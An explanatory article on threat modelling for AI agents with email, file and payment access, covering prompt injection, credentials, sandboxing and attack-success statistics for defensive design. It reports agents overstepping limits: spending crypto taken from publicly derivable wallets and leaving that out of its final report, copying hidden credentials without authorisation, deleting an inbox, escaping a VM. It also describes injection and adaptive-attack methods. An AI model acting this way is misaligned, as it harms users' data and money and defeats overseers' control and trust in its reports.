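# Threat modelling for AI agents that handle email, files or payments: isolation, credentials and launch timing

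## What the agent can reach and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. Companies now let agents read their customers' email, open their files and move their money. Such an agent can do much of a clerk's work, but it can also send one customer's contract to another or pay refunds the company does not owe. Security engineers prepare for these failures by writing a threat model, which describes what is worth protecting, who or what could harm it and how, and what stops them. An agent's threat model has to start with what the agent can reach and what determines its next action.

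An invented firm, with invented figures, illustrates the size of the risks. The firm sells software to 500 business customers and runs an agent on its support desk. The agent reads and answers the 200 emails that the support inbox receives from outside the firm each day. It can open the customer folders, which hold 40 files per customer, or 20,000 in all. It can also issue refunds, and on a normal day it makes 25, averaging $60 each, for a total of $1,500.

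### One email, followed through the agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) only takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, known as the context, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a refund of $60 on a particular invoice.

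*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. A support agent would work in much the same way. Suppose a customer writes that the firm charged her twice in March and asks for a $60 refund.

1. The new message wakes the harness, which assembles a context: the firm's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any stored notes, and the task that a member of staff has set, which is to answer new support mail.
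2. Software on the model's server converts the context into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates more tokens, which turn back into text as a tool call asking for the new message.
3. The harness fetches the message from the mail service and adds its full text to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context to the model. This time the output is a request for the customer's invoices, so the harness opens the folder and adds what it finds there. Another round produces a call to the refund tool, and another a reply to the customer.
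5. Eventually the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

Everything the model does to the outside world, including the mailbox and the payment account, passes through the harness and the services behind it. These are ordinary programs that can reject the model's requests.

The risk begins at step 3, when whatever the sender chose to write joins the firm's instructions and the task in the context. The course slides in UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens". Harnesses label passages with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, and Bolin lists four, from system at the top to assistant at the bottom. But these labels are also input, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who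 is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its label. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used personal agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

Suppose the customer's email also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to attach another customer's contracts to the reply. A person reading the email would see nothing unusual. This is prompt injection, which is text that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, as it does here, so the attacker needs no account on the system. The UT Austin slides cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

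Many injections need no hidden text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives the target with a plausible request. This is a problem for support desks because their normal work is handling plausible requests from strangers.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from typed-in data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token. He prefers an older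 comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone without it tricks into acting for them. He calls models "inherently confusable" and says designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

### Credentials, limits and blast radius

The possible harm depends on what the agent's tools can do, which in turn depends on their credentials. A credential is a secret that a service accepts as proof of authority, such as a password or an API key (a string that identifies a program to a service). The service cannot distinguish a thief who presents the credential from its rightful holder.

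An access token is a credential that a service issues to a program for limited purposes, and usually for a limited time. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of its own agents and their failures, describes how each session of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, gets its own token with reduced permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own access.

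Many tokens are issued through OAuth, the standard behind the screen where a mail provider asks whether an application may, for example, read your messages. If you agree, the provider gives the application a token without sharing your password. A token's scope is the list of actions and data it permits. If the support agent's mail token covers only reading, the mail service will reject any attempt to send, whatever the model has written. But the account holder consents only once, to the application, and the token then works for every action within its scope, including one triggered by a stranger's email.

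A sandbox is an execution environment whose limits are set from outside the program running in it. If the support agent writes a script to add up a spreadsheet of invoices, the script runs in the sandbox and can access only the files that the sandbox exposes. Egress is data leaving the system, and egress control is a set of rules, enforced outside the agent, that limit which outside addresses and functions it can send data to. The easiest way for data to leave through a support agent is in the reply to the customer, although people tend to picture egress as an upload to an unknown server.

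Blast radius is the most damage that can follow if somebody hijacks the agent or it goes wrong by itself. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. By its account, training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every new capability and permission. For the invented support agent, with no limits beyond the tools themselves, the gap between ordinary use and possible damage looks like this:

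| What the agent uses | On an ordinary day | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 200 outside emails read and answered | All stored mail, sent to any address |
| Customer folders | 40 files for each customer who writes | 20,000 files belonging to 500 customers |
| Refund tool | 25 refunds, $1,500 in total | Whatever the payment service will pay out |

To answer one customer, the agent needs at most one five-hundredth of the files it can open.

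### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start: with the user, with the model, or with an attacker outside.

Users can do harm deliberately or through carelessness. The support agent's users are the firm's own staff, who might have it refund a friend or clear out a folder they have misunderstood. Customers who write in are outsiders, even if the firm has known them for years, because nobody has authorised them to instruct the agent. A careless user can do harm just by running someone else's prompt, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25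 runs. Although an attacker had written the prompt, the instruction came from the user. The defences trained into the model detect departures from what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect.

Sometimes the model does harm that nobody asked for. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 such cases on OpenAI's public list of incidents among its own agents by mid-October. In one case, from 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed some cryptocurrency to finish a test task. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, it first tried the free dispensers that developers use. When those failed, it wrote a script that derived wallets from publicly known recovery phrases, found one with funds in it and spent them. Its written reasoning addressed whether it had permission and justified the spending on the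 ground that the owner had in effect abandoned the funds. Its final report left out where the money came from, and OpenAI discovered the episode three months later. The coins belonged to a test network and had no real value. If the model had had access to a live payment credential, the same sequence would have spent somebody's money, and the final report would have shown no sign of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case closer to office work. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read its files in cloud storage. Without the user's authorisation, the model searched hidden stores of saved credentials, copied access tokens to the machine running the job and restarted it. OpenAI also replayed past internal coding sessions with the new model in simulation. The new model was more likely than its predecessor to take actions that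 a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although the absolute rate stayed low. These were coding agents inside an AI company, many of them set to work persistently for long periods, so the rate is a poor guide to how a support-desk agent would behave. The risk that an agent may use any credential it can find is more likely to carry over. A better model may not remove the problem. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways round restrictions, including ones that nobody thought to write down.

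Outside attackers are the most familiar of the three. They can attack the harness and its network connections by conventional means, or they can email the support address. Current models resist most injections. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score against known attacks arriving through connectors, the links between a model and services such as mail. It scored 0.910 out of 1 against stronger attacks aimed at search and function calling. These results are not good enough for a public inbox, because the attacker chooses how often to try. A hundred attempts spread over a month would add only three or four emails a day to the usual 200.

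### Why an instruction is not an access control

The firm should include in the agent's standing instructions a rule that it must open only the folder of the customer who wrote, since the rule is easy to add and the model will usually comply. An access control, by contrast, is a check outside the model that blocks a forbidden request every time, whatever text led to it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the same setup had worked on a small trial mailbox, and that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering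 it to stop by instant message. Both the rule and the order to stop were text instructions that the model could fail to follow, and the mail service did not require confirmation before deletions.

The size of the real inbox seems to have contributed to the failure. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, a routine step in long sessions. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, as Bolin describes for Codex. The shorter version can omit a rule that the user stated at the start, even without an attack.

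The model reads the instruction in the same context as an attacker's text, and may follow the attacker's text instead. Pirch and colleagues found that much of the security guidance for the agents they studied is in plain text files that the harness feeds to the model. They class this guidance as suggestion rather than enforcement, because only the model applies it and later text can override it. Anthropic likewise says that its own system prompts and training shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it can do.

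The remedy is to move the rule out of the prompt. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, and three colleagues. They recommend that the company's existing permission system limit each query to what the user may see, and filter the results before they reach the agent's context. An agent should not be able to retrieve a record that the person it acts for cannot open in the ordinary application.

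The support agent needs a slightly different version, because the staff who run it are allowed to see every folder, while the customer it is answering is allowed to see only one. The harness, or the file service behind it, has to identify the customer from something harder to forge than an email's sender line, and return only that customer's 40 files. If the model requests any of the other 19,960, the file service will reject the request.

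## Drawing up the threat model

A file service that returns only one customer's folder prevents one kind of failure. To find other kinds, the team has to trace where data enters the agent, what the agent can do with it and who could be harmed. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor in this field, recommends doing this at the design stage. It suggests starting with an inventory of every data source, model and connected tool, and a map of how data and actions flow between them.

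### Mapping the agent

The support agent's map has seven flows:

1. An outside sender's email passes through the mail service to the harness, which adds it to the context.
2. The harness sends the context to the model provider's server and receives tool calls in return.
3. The harness fetches files from the customer folders and adds their text to the context.
4. The harness sends refund requests to the payment service, which moves money out of the firm's account.
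5. The harness hands replies and attachments to the mail service, which delivers them outside the firm.
6. The harness keeps a log, and saves notes that it loads into later sessions.
7. Staff write the standing instructions and set the tasks.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that warrant different levels of trust. One lies where email arrives from outside, and another between the model and the harness. Any text in the context may have shaped a tool call, so the harness has to check each call as it would a request from a stranger. The customer folders also need boundaries between them, because the firm's 500 customers are tenants, organisations that share one system and must not see each other's data. A saved note can cross these boundaries if the agent writes it while answering one tenant and the harness loads it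 when the agent is answering another.

Where the boundaries go depends on whom the team trusts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for injection defences, treats the user and the harness as trusted and places the boundary between the agent and the data it reads. That works for a study of injection, but a firm that copied it would leave out threats from its own staff.

The assets are whatever the firm would mind losing. Here they include the stored mail, the 20,000 customer files, the payment account, the credentials and the log. The support address is also an asset because customers trust mail from it, so a hijacked agent could send them convincing phishing messages from it.

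The next step is to list every place where an outsider's text can reach the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker without access to the conversation between user and agent can still place content somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. For the support agent, the list includes the subject line, the sender's display name, attachments, older messages quoted in the thread and any file a customer has uploaded. It also includes any notes the agent wrote after reading an email.

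The threat model should identify who can write to each store, regardless of who owns it. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a file with hostile instructions into the agent's context. Internal channels can also expose agents to such instructions. After the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack.

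The last list covers actions that can cause harm. It should include small actions as well as obvious ones such as sending, deleting and refunding. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which an injected instruction makes an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though no data leaves and no money moves. A similar injection could make the support agent hide a customer's notice of cancellation.

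### Eight threats to the support agent

The team can now write each threat as a source, a path, an action and the damage. An engineer can't tell what to build from an entry that reads only "prompt injection". The path has to be specific enough that someone can point to where on the map a check would interrupt it.

| Source | Path | Action | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Hidden instruction in an email | Agent attaches another customer's contracts to its reply | Any of the 20,000 files reaches the attacker |
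| Impostor | Email with a forged sender line | Agent answers as if to the real customer | That customer's 40 files |
| Outside attacker | Plausible complaint about a double charge | Agent issues refunds the firm does not owe | Whatever the payment service will pay out |
| Outside attacker | Email that leads the agent to save a note | Harness loads the note in later sessions | Hostile replies to many customers, even after staff delete the email |
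| Nobody | Two customers with similar names | Agent quotes one tenant's prices to the other | A leak between tenants |
| Nobody | Compaction drops a rule from the context | Agent deletes mail it should keep | All stored mail, if no backup exists |
| Member of staff | Prompt pasted from someone else's message | Agent exports customer folders | Files lost, with a log that shows an authorised user |
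| The model | File service rejects a request | Agent finds a saved credential and tries again with it | Everything that credential opens |

Threats without an attacker are easy to leave out because security teams are used to looking for attackers. Nityesh Agarwal, an engineer at the media and consulting company Every, built an agent called Claudie that works alongside the consulting staff. Outsiders found its unpublished email address and sent it phishing messages in the name of the chief executive. Agarwal still considers accidental leaks the most likely day-to-day threat. In such a leak, someone asks a casual question and the agent, trying to help, answers with data that person should not see.

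The damage column should hold the worst outcome the agent's access permits, assuming nobody notices straight away. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message also gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. A normal-looking reply to the customer is therefore poor evidence that the agent did nothing harmful.

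### Two quick tests

Drawing the whole table takes time, but two short tests can show early whether a design is in trouble. The older, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), checks whether an agent combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can make it fetch the data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, and notes that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route for sending data out.

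The support agent has all three capabilities once it can read the inbox, open the folders and reply. But the test covers only data theft, so it misses a refund paid on a false complaint, which loses the firm money without exposing any private file.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

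- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" is to alter something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. A session ends when the agent starts again with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check.

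Meta gives the example of an attacker who uses a spam message to try to turn an email assistant against its owner. A developer can guard against this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or by running it in a test environment that contains nothing worth stealing. The developer can also limit what the assistant sends, so that it writes only to trusted recipients or waits for a person to check each draft.

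A support desk cannot give up A, since its job is to read mail from strangers, but it can narrow the other two. If the file service exposes only the verified customer's 40 files, and replies go only to that customer's address on record, a hijacked agent can leak only what the customer is already allowed to see, and only to that customer. The agent technically still has all three properties, so Meta would still want supervision. The narrowed agent is far less dangerous than the original, but the rule doesn't distinguish between them because it counts properties without measuring how much of each an agent has.

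In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of changing state, which covers harms that the trifecta leaves out. In a later update to the post, he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and state changes as safe, although this pair can do harm without any private data. For instance, an agent that can only read support mail and close tickets might close every open ticket because of instructions in one email.

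Neither test covers mistakes. Suppose an agent reads mail only from colleagues and can file or delete it. It passes Meta's rule because it has B and C but not A, and Willison's because it reads no untrusted content. It could still empty the inbox, as OpenClaw began to do with Summer Yue's. Meta lists agent mistakes, excessive privileges and users who approve warnings without reading them among the threats its rule does not address. Failing either test is a good reason to redesign or supervise the agent, but an agent that passes both still needs to be checked against most of the table.

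### What the published frameworks add

Several published frameworks help a team find threats missing from its own table. STRIDE, which originated at Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team checks each part of the map for all six. For the support agent, this turns up at least two threats that the table lacks. One is denial of service, such as a flood of long emails that runs up the model bill and delays real customers. The other is repudiation, in which someone can deny an action because no record proves it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the agent version of this problem, in which the operator cannot determine which tool call or decision caused a failure.

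STRIDE predates language models, so it misses some of the threats to agents. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers some of these in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and agents that go wrong by themselves. The list works best as a check on a table the team has already drafted, because it doesn't include details specific to the firm, such as its folders or refund limits.

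The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. It is most useful for threats that start in one layer and cause damage in another, and for systems with several agents. A firm with one support agent will get less from it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. One of its scenarios is similar to the support agent. A company lets an agent handle support tickets and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component.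 The agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The table above is missing a row for a compromised supplier.

The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding dangers that arise from interactions between parts, even when no single part is broken. The analyst considers what happens if the system performs each action wrongly, not at all, or at the wrong time. For refunds, this identifies three failures that can happen without an attacker: a refund that wasn't owed, a refund that is never paid, and a second payment made because the first confirmation arrived late.

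Their firmest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invented support agent, as designed, does not qualify because it opens contracts and moves money. They also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work. An ordinary program can compare two charges and refund the duplicate without a language model.

### How often injections succeed

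A team that wants to estimate the likelihood of each threat will find many published figures for prompt injection, such as Anthropic's 0.1 percent for a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.7. These figures may not be reliable forecasts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.001, a hundred attempts give a 9.5 percent chance. If two of the 200 emails a day are hostile, the same *p* gives a 6 percent chance over a month (60 attempts) and a 52 percent chance over a year (730 attempts).

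The measured results do not follow the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier model at one, ten and a hundred attempts, which allow the same comparison:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
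| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

The formula's estimate is too high each time. One likely reason is that an average hides differences between targets. For example, a test might have 100 scenarios, of which 94 are unbreakable and six give way to one attempt in 60. The average success rate on a single attempt is then 0.1 percent. After 100 attempts on each scenario, about 4.9 percent of the scenarios have been broken, which is close to the measured result for Opus 4.7. A real firm runs one agent and does not know which group that agent belongs to. The formula gives a yearly risk of 52 percent from 730 hostile emails, but the risk would be near 100 percent in the breakable group and zero in the other.

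Other effects raise the risk. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Attacks also transfer between models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others. An attacker can therefore test emails elsewhere and may send the firm only the one that works.

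Attack success rates also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a system through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

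A firm's own instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested email agents on ordinary phishing, which targets people and contains no instructions aimed at a model. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1 percent of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97 percent when they put efficiency first. The emails were synthetic and the task was to classify them, so the numbers do not carry over to injection. They do show that a figure for the model alone is of little use once a firm has written its own prompt.

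Newer models have become more robust to injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that more capable models were not reliably more robust, and that models seldom refused an injected instruction outright.

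### What adaptive attackers do to the defences

Vendors also sell filters and other defences meant to catch injections before the model acts on them, often with high detection rates. These rates depend on the attacker. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker watches what fails and changes the next attempt.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's rules), using attacks adapted to each defence. Attackers' success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1 percent under static attack to above 95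 percent. The researchers gave their attackers larger computing budgets than an ordinary fraudster would have, to find out whether a defence could hold at all.

Ma and colleagues used an attacker with far fewer resources, which saw only whether an attempt worked and had six rounds of revision. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28 percent of the adapted ones. PIGuard and a similar product also reduced by a quarter to a half the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed.

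For a support desk, the most relevant finding is that attacks succeeded most often on the most vaguely worded tasks. Some requests name the action and every detail, such as a change to a given address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying an attached bill. The vaguest, such as "Answer new support mail", leave the action itself to whatever the agent reads. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, static attacks succeeded on 87.5 percent of the vaguest tasks, against 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two kinds. In support mail, an injection can be phrased as an ordinary customer request, which leaves a filter for suspicious commands little to detect.

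Defences that limit the agent's actions did better. Some work out from the user's request which tools the agent will need and block the rest. Others track where each value came from, so that an account number from an email cannot be used in a payment. Three such systems, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11 percent even on the vaguest tasks. But they do so partly by allowing only read-only tools when the request is vague, and a support agent under that policy might be unable to pay a refund. DRIFT lowered the task completion rate by 18 to 25 percentage points on two of the models, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7.

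Training may still help. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training models against a simulated attacker that was rewarded for varied attacks. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and average success rates on the two models tested were 2.92 and 3.75 percent. These rates are much lower than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, though the attackers in the two studies did not have the same resources.

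### Likelihood or worst damage

Practitioners disagree about how to use such numbers. Risk managers usually multiply each threat's likelihood by its damage and deal with the highest-scoring threats first. The six agencies recommend a broader version, which classifies an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The opposing view is that likelihood should hardly count where an attacker can choose the input. David C's advice to plan for a successful injection is consistent with this view, and Willison says that a product that stops 95 percent of attacks would count as a failure in web security.

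If a firm ranks threats by multiplying probability by cost, the order can depend on a probability nobody knows. Suppose the support agent pays one mistaken $60 refund a week, or $3,120 a year, and a leak of every customer's files would cost the firm $2 million. If the leak has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in a year, its expected cost is $2,000, and the mistaken refunds rank first. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is $200,000, and the leak ranks first. The firm can't use a benchmark to determine which probability is closer to the truth for its own agent.

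Scoring by damage alone puts most threats at the top of the table, because almost any useful agent can do something terrible. It also ignores real progress. Agarwal observes that models get better at spotting injections with every release, while the other defences do not improve by themselves. Anthropic argues that as agents take over the work of whole teams, the downside of not using them grows, which favours adoption provided the products can be made safe.

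Anthropic's practice suggests a way to combine the two. It advises designing containment before steering the model's behaviour, and in April 2026 it judged the blast radius of its Claude Mythos Preview model too large for release. For the support agent, this means setting hard limits according to the worst damage it could do, so they go around the other customers' files, the stored mail and the payment account. The firm can then use estimates of likelihood to order the remaining work, where a wrong estimate would do less harm. Reversibility matters at both stages, because the firm may recover a mistaken refund but cannot recall a contract emailed to a stranger.

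### Testing the table for gaps

The table is still only a list of fears until the team knows what would stop each one. Agarwal's guide for Every offers a simple way to find out. It sorts defences into four layers, and the team takes each threat through all of them:

- **Least access:** does the agent have the data or the account at all?
- **Programmatic:** does code outside the model block the action?
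- **Prompt-based:** do the agent's instructions forbid it?
- **Observability:** would the logs show it?

Agarwal considers a threat covered if a programmatic control catches it. If only the instructions and the logs catch it, it is a known risk, which is acceptable for actions that are not catastrophic. If nothing catches it, the team has found a true gap and must fix it or explicitly accept it.

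Agarwal ran the test on Claudie and found two weaknesses. A colleague without administrator rights could inherit an administrator's permissions by continuing a conversation the administrator had started. Nobody had put the browser commands on the list of blocked tools, so only the agent's instructions stopped such colleagues from having it post or send things through a web browser. A team finds flaws like these by going through its own set-up, since no general list of threats would mention them.

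The test is only as reliable as the controls it counts. Claudie's rules for blocking dangerous commands match known patterns, and Agarwal concedes that a determined attacker may get round them. Logs record a refund only after the money has gone. Every gave its agent wide access first and cut it back once the staff knew what it could do, whereas the six agencies recommend starting with little access and adding more. Starting with wide access shows sooner which permissions the work needs, but it exposes real data before the controls exist. With 500 customers' files at stake, the agencies' approach is better.

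Suppose the firm has so far installed only the file service that releases one verified customer's folder. That stops both the hidden instruction to attach another customer's contracts and the mix-up between similar names. It stops the impostor only if the identity check works. Against false refund claims and mistaken deletions, the firm has only instructions and logs, which are too little for actions that could empty the payment account or the mailbox. Nothing prevents a poisoned note from reaching the next session. Whether the agent can pick up a saved credential depends on what else is on the machine where its code runs.

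## Isolating the agent: code, files and network

The support agent sometimes needs to run code, such as a script that adds up a customer's invoices. If the script runs on the same machine as the harness, with the same permissions, it can open any file or saved credential there, even if none of the agent's other tools can. An isolation stack prevents this with layers that limit where the agent's code runs, which files it can open and which network addresses it can contact.

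Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, distinguishes two boundaries around an agent's sandbox. The first separates the sandbox from the host, the machine it runs on, and protects the host's files and programs. The second separates the sandbox from every other machine and keeps the data inside from leaving. A team has to check both, because a sandbox that protects the host perfectly may still let a hijacked agent upload every file inside. Many people have neither boundary. In Prasakis's survey of professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, fewer than 40 percent of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The survey was informal, so the figure is only a rough indication.

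### What stands between the code and the host

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why a harness can't rely on inspecting commands before running them. Once a command starts another program, the harness can't monitor or control that program, so an attacker can use a permitted program to run a forbidden one. Operating system controls apply to every program that the agent's code starts, however it is started.

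The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the disk, memory and network. A program opens a file or a connection by making a system call to the kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls may let a hostile program take over the whole machine. Sandbox technologies differ mainly in what they put between the agent's code and the host's kernel.

Operating-system sandboxes, like Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, run a program under restrictions that the host's kernel enforces, such as no network and write access to only one folder. They are light and start quickly, but the program still makes system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor's security introduction describes such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. The team can block system calls the program doesn't need, but ordinary software needs many. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker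 and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 different calls for a typical Ubuntu Linux installation, against 15 for a trivial program.

Containers, the standard way to package server software, also share the host's kernel unless the operator adds stronger isolation. Prasakis considers them weaker than virtual machines but doesn't rank Seatbelt, because its strength depends on the threat model.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program that intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself, using its own reimplementation of Linux. If a script asks for its process number, for example, gVisor replies from its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. An attacker who wants to break out has to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

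The second kernel slows some operations, and software that depends on a Linux feature missing from gVisor will not work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and a slowdown of 20 to 40 percent when reading files in sequence. A call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the delays hardly affected response times.

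A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system, including its own guest kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it from the host. The agent's code can use the guest kernel freely. Even if it takes over that kernel, it must still break through the software that supplies the virtual hardware before it can reach the host. In a conventional VM, this software is large. QEMU, a common choice, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, partly because it emulates many kinds of device.

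A micro-VM leaves out most of those devices. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and, according to Agache and colleagues, starts running an application in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. However, micro-VMs need either a physical server or a cloud machine that allows one VM to run inside another, as *Sandman* (2026) notes in describing a sandbox service for training agents.

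The approximate start-up times below come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), except the one for full VMs, which comes from Agache and colleagues.

| Technology | Between the agent's code and the host's kernel | Start-up | Main cost of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt, bubblewrap | Rules that the host's kernel enforces | 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Rules to adjust for each program |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program | 200 ms | Slower file access, and some software does not run |
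| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | A guest kernel and a small monitor program | 100 ms | Physical servers or nested virtualisation |
| Full VM | A guest kernel and a large monitor program | Seconds | Memory set aside for each VM |

Network rules slow start-up. *Sandman* reports a median creation time of 2.2 seconds without network guards and 3.7 seconds with them. Speed matters most to coding agents, which may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for such agents. It combines several of Linux's built-in restrictions and adds about 5 milliseconds, but they still recommend a micro-VM where hostile code from several tenants shares a machine.

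Even a VM may not contain the strongest models. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary VM. It succeeded three times, the last after Dinaburg had rebuilt the VM software from the latest source. Dinaburg could tell the model to escape and give it hours to try, whereas someone who emails the support desk has much less control over the agent. Still, the result is a good reason to limit how long the agent's code can run and to keep anything worth stealing off the host.

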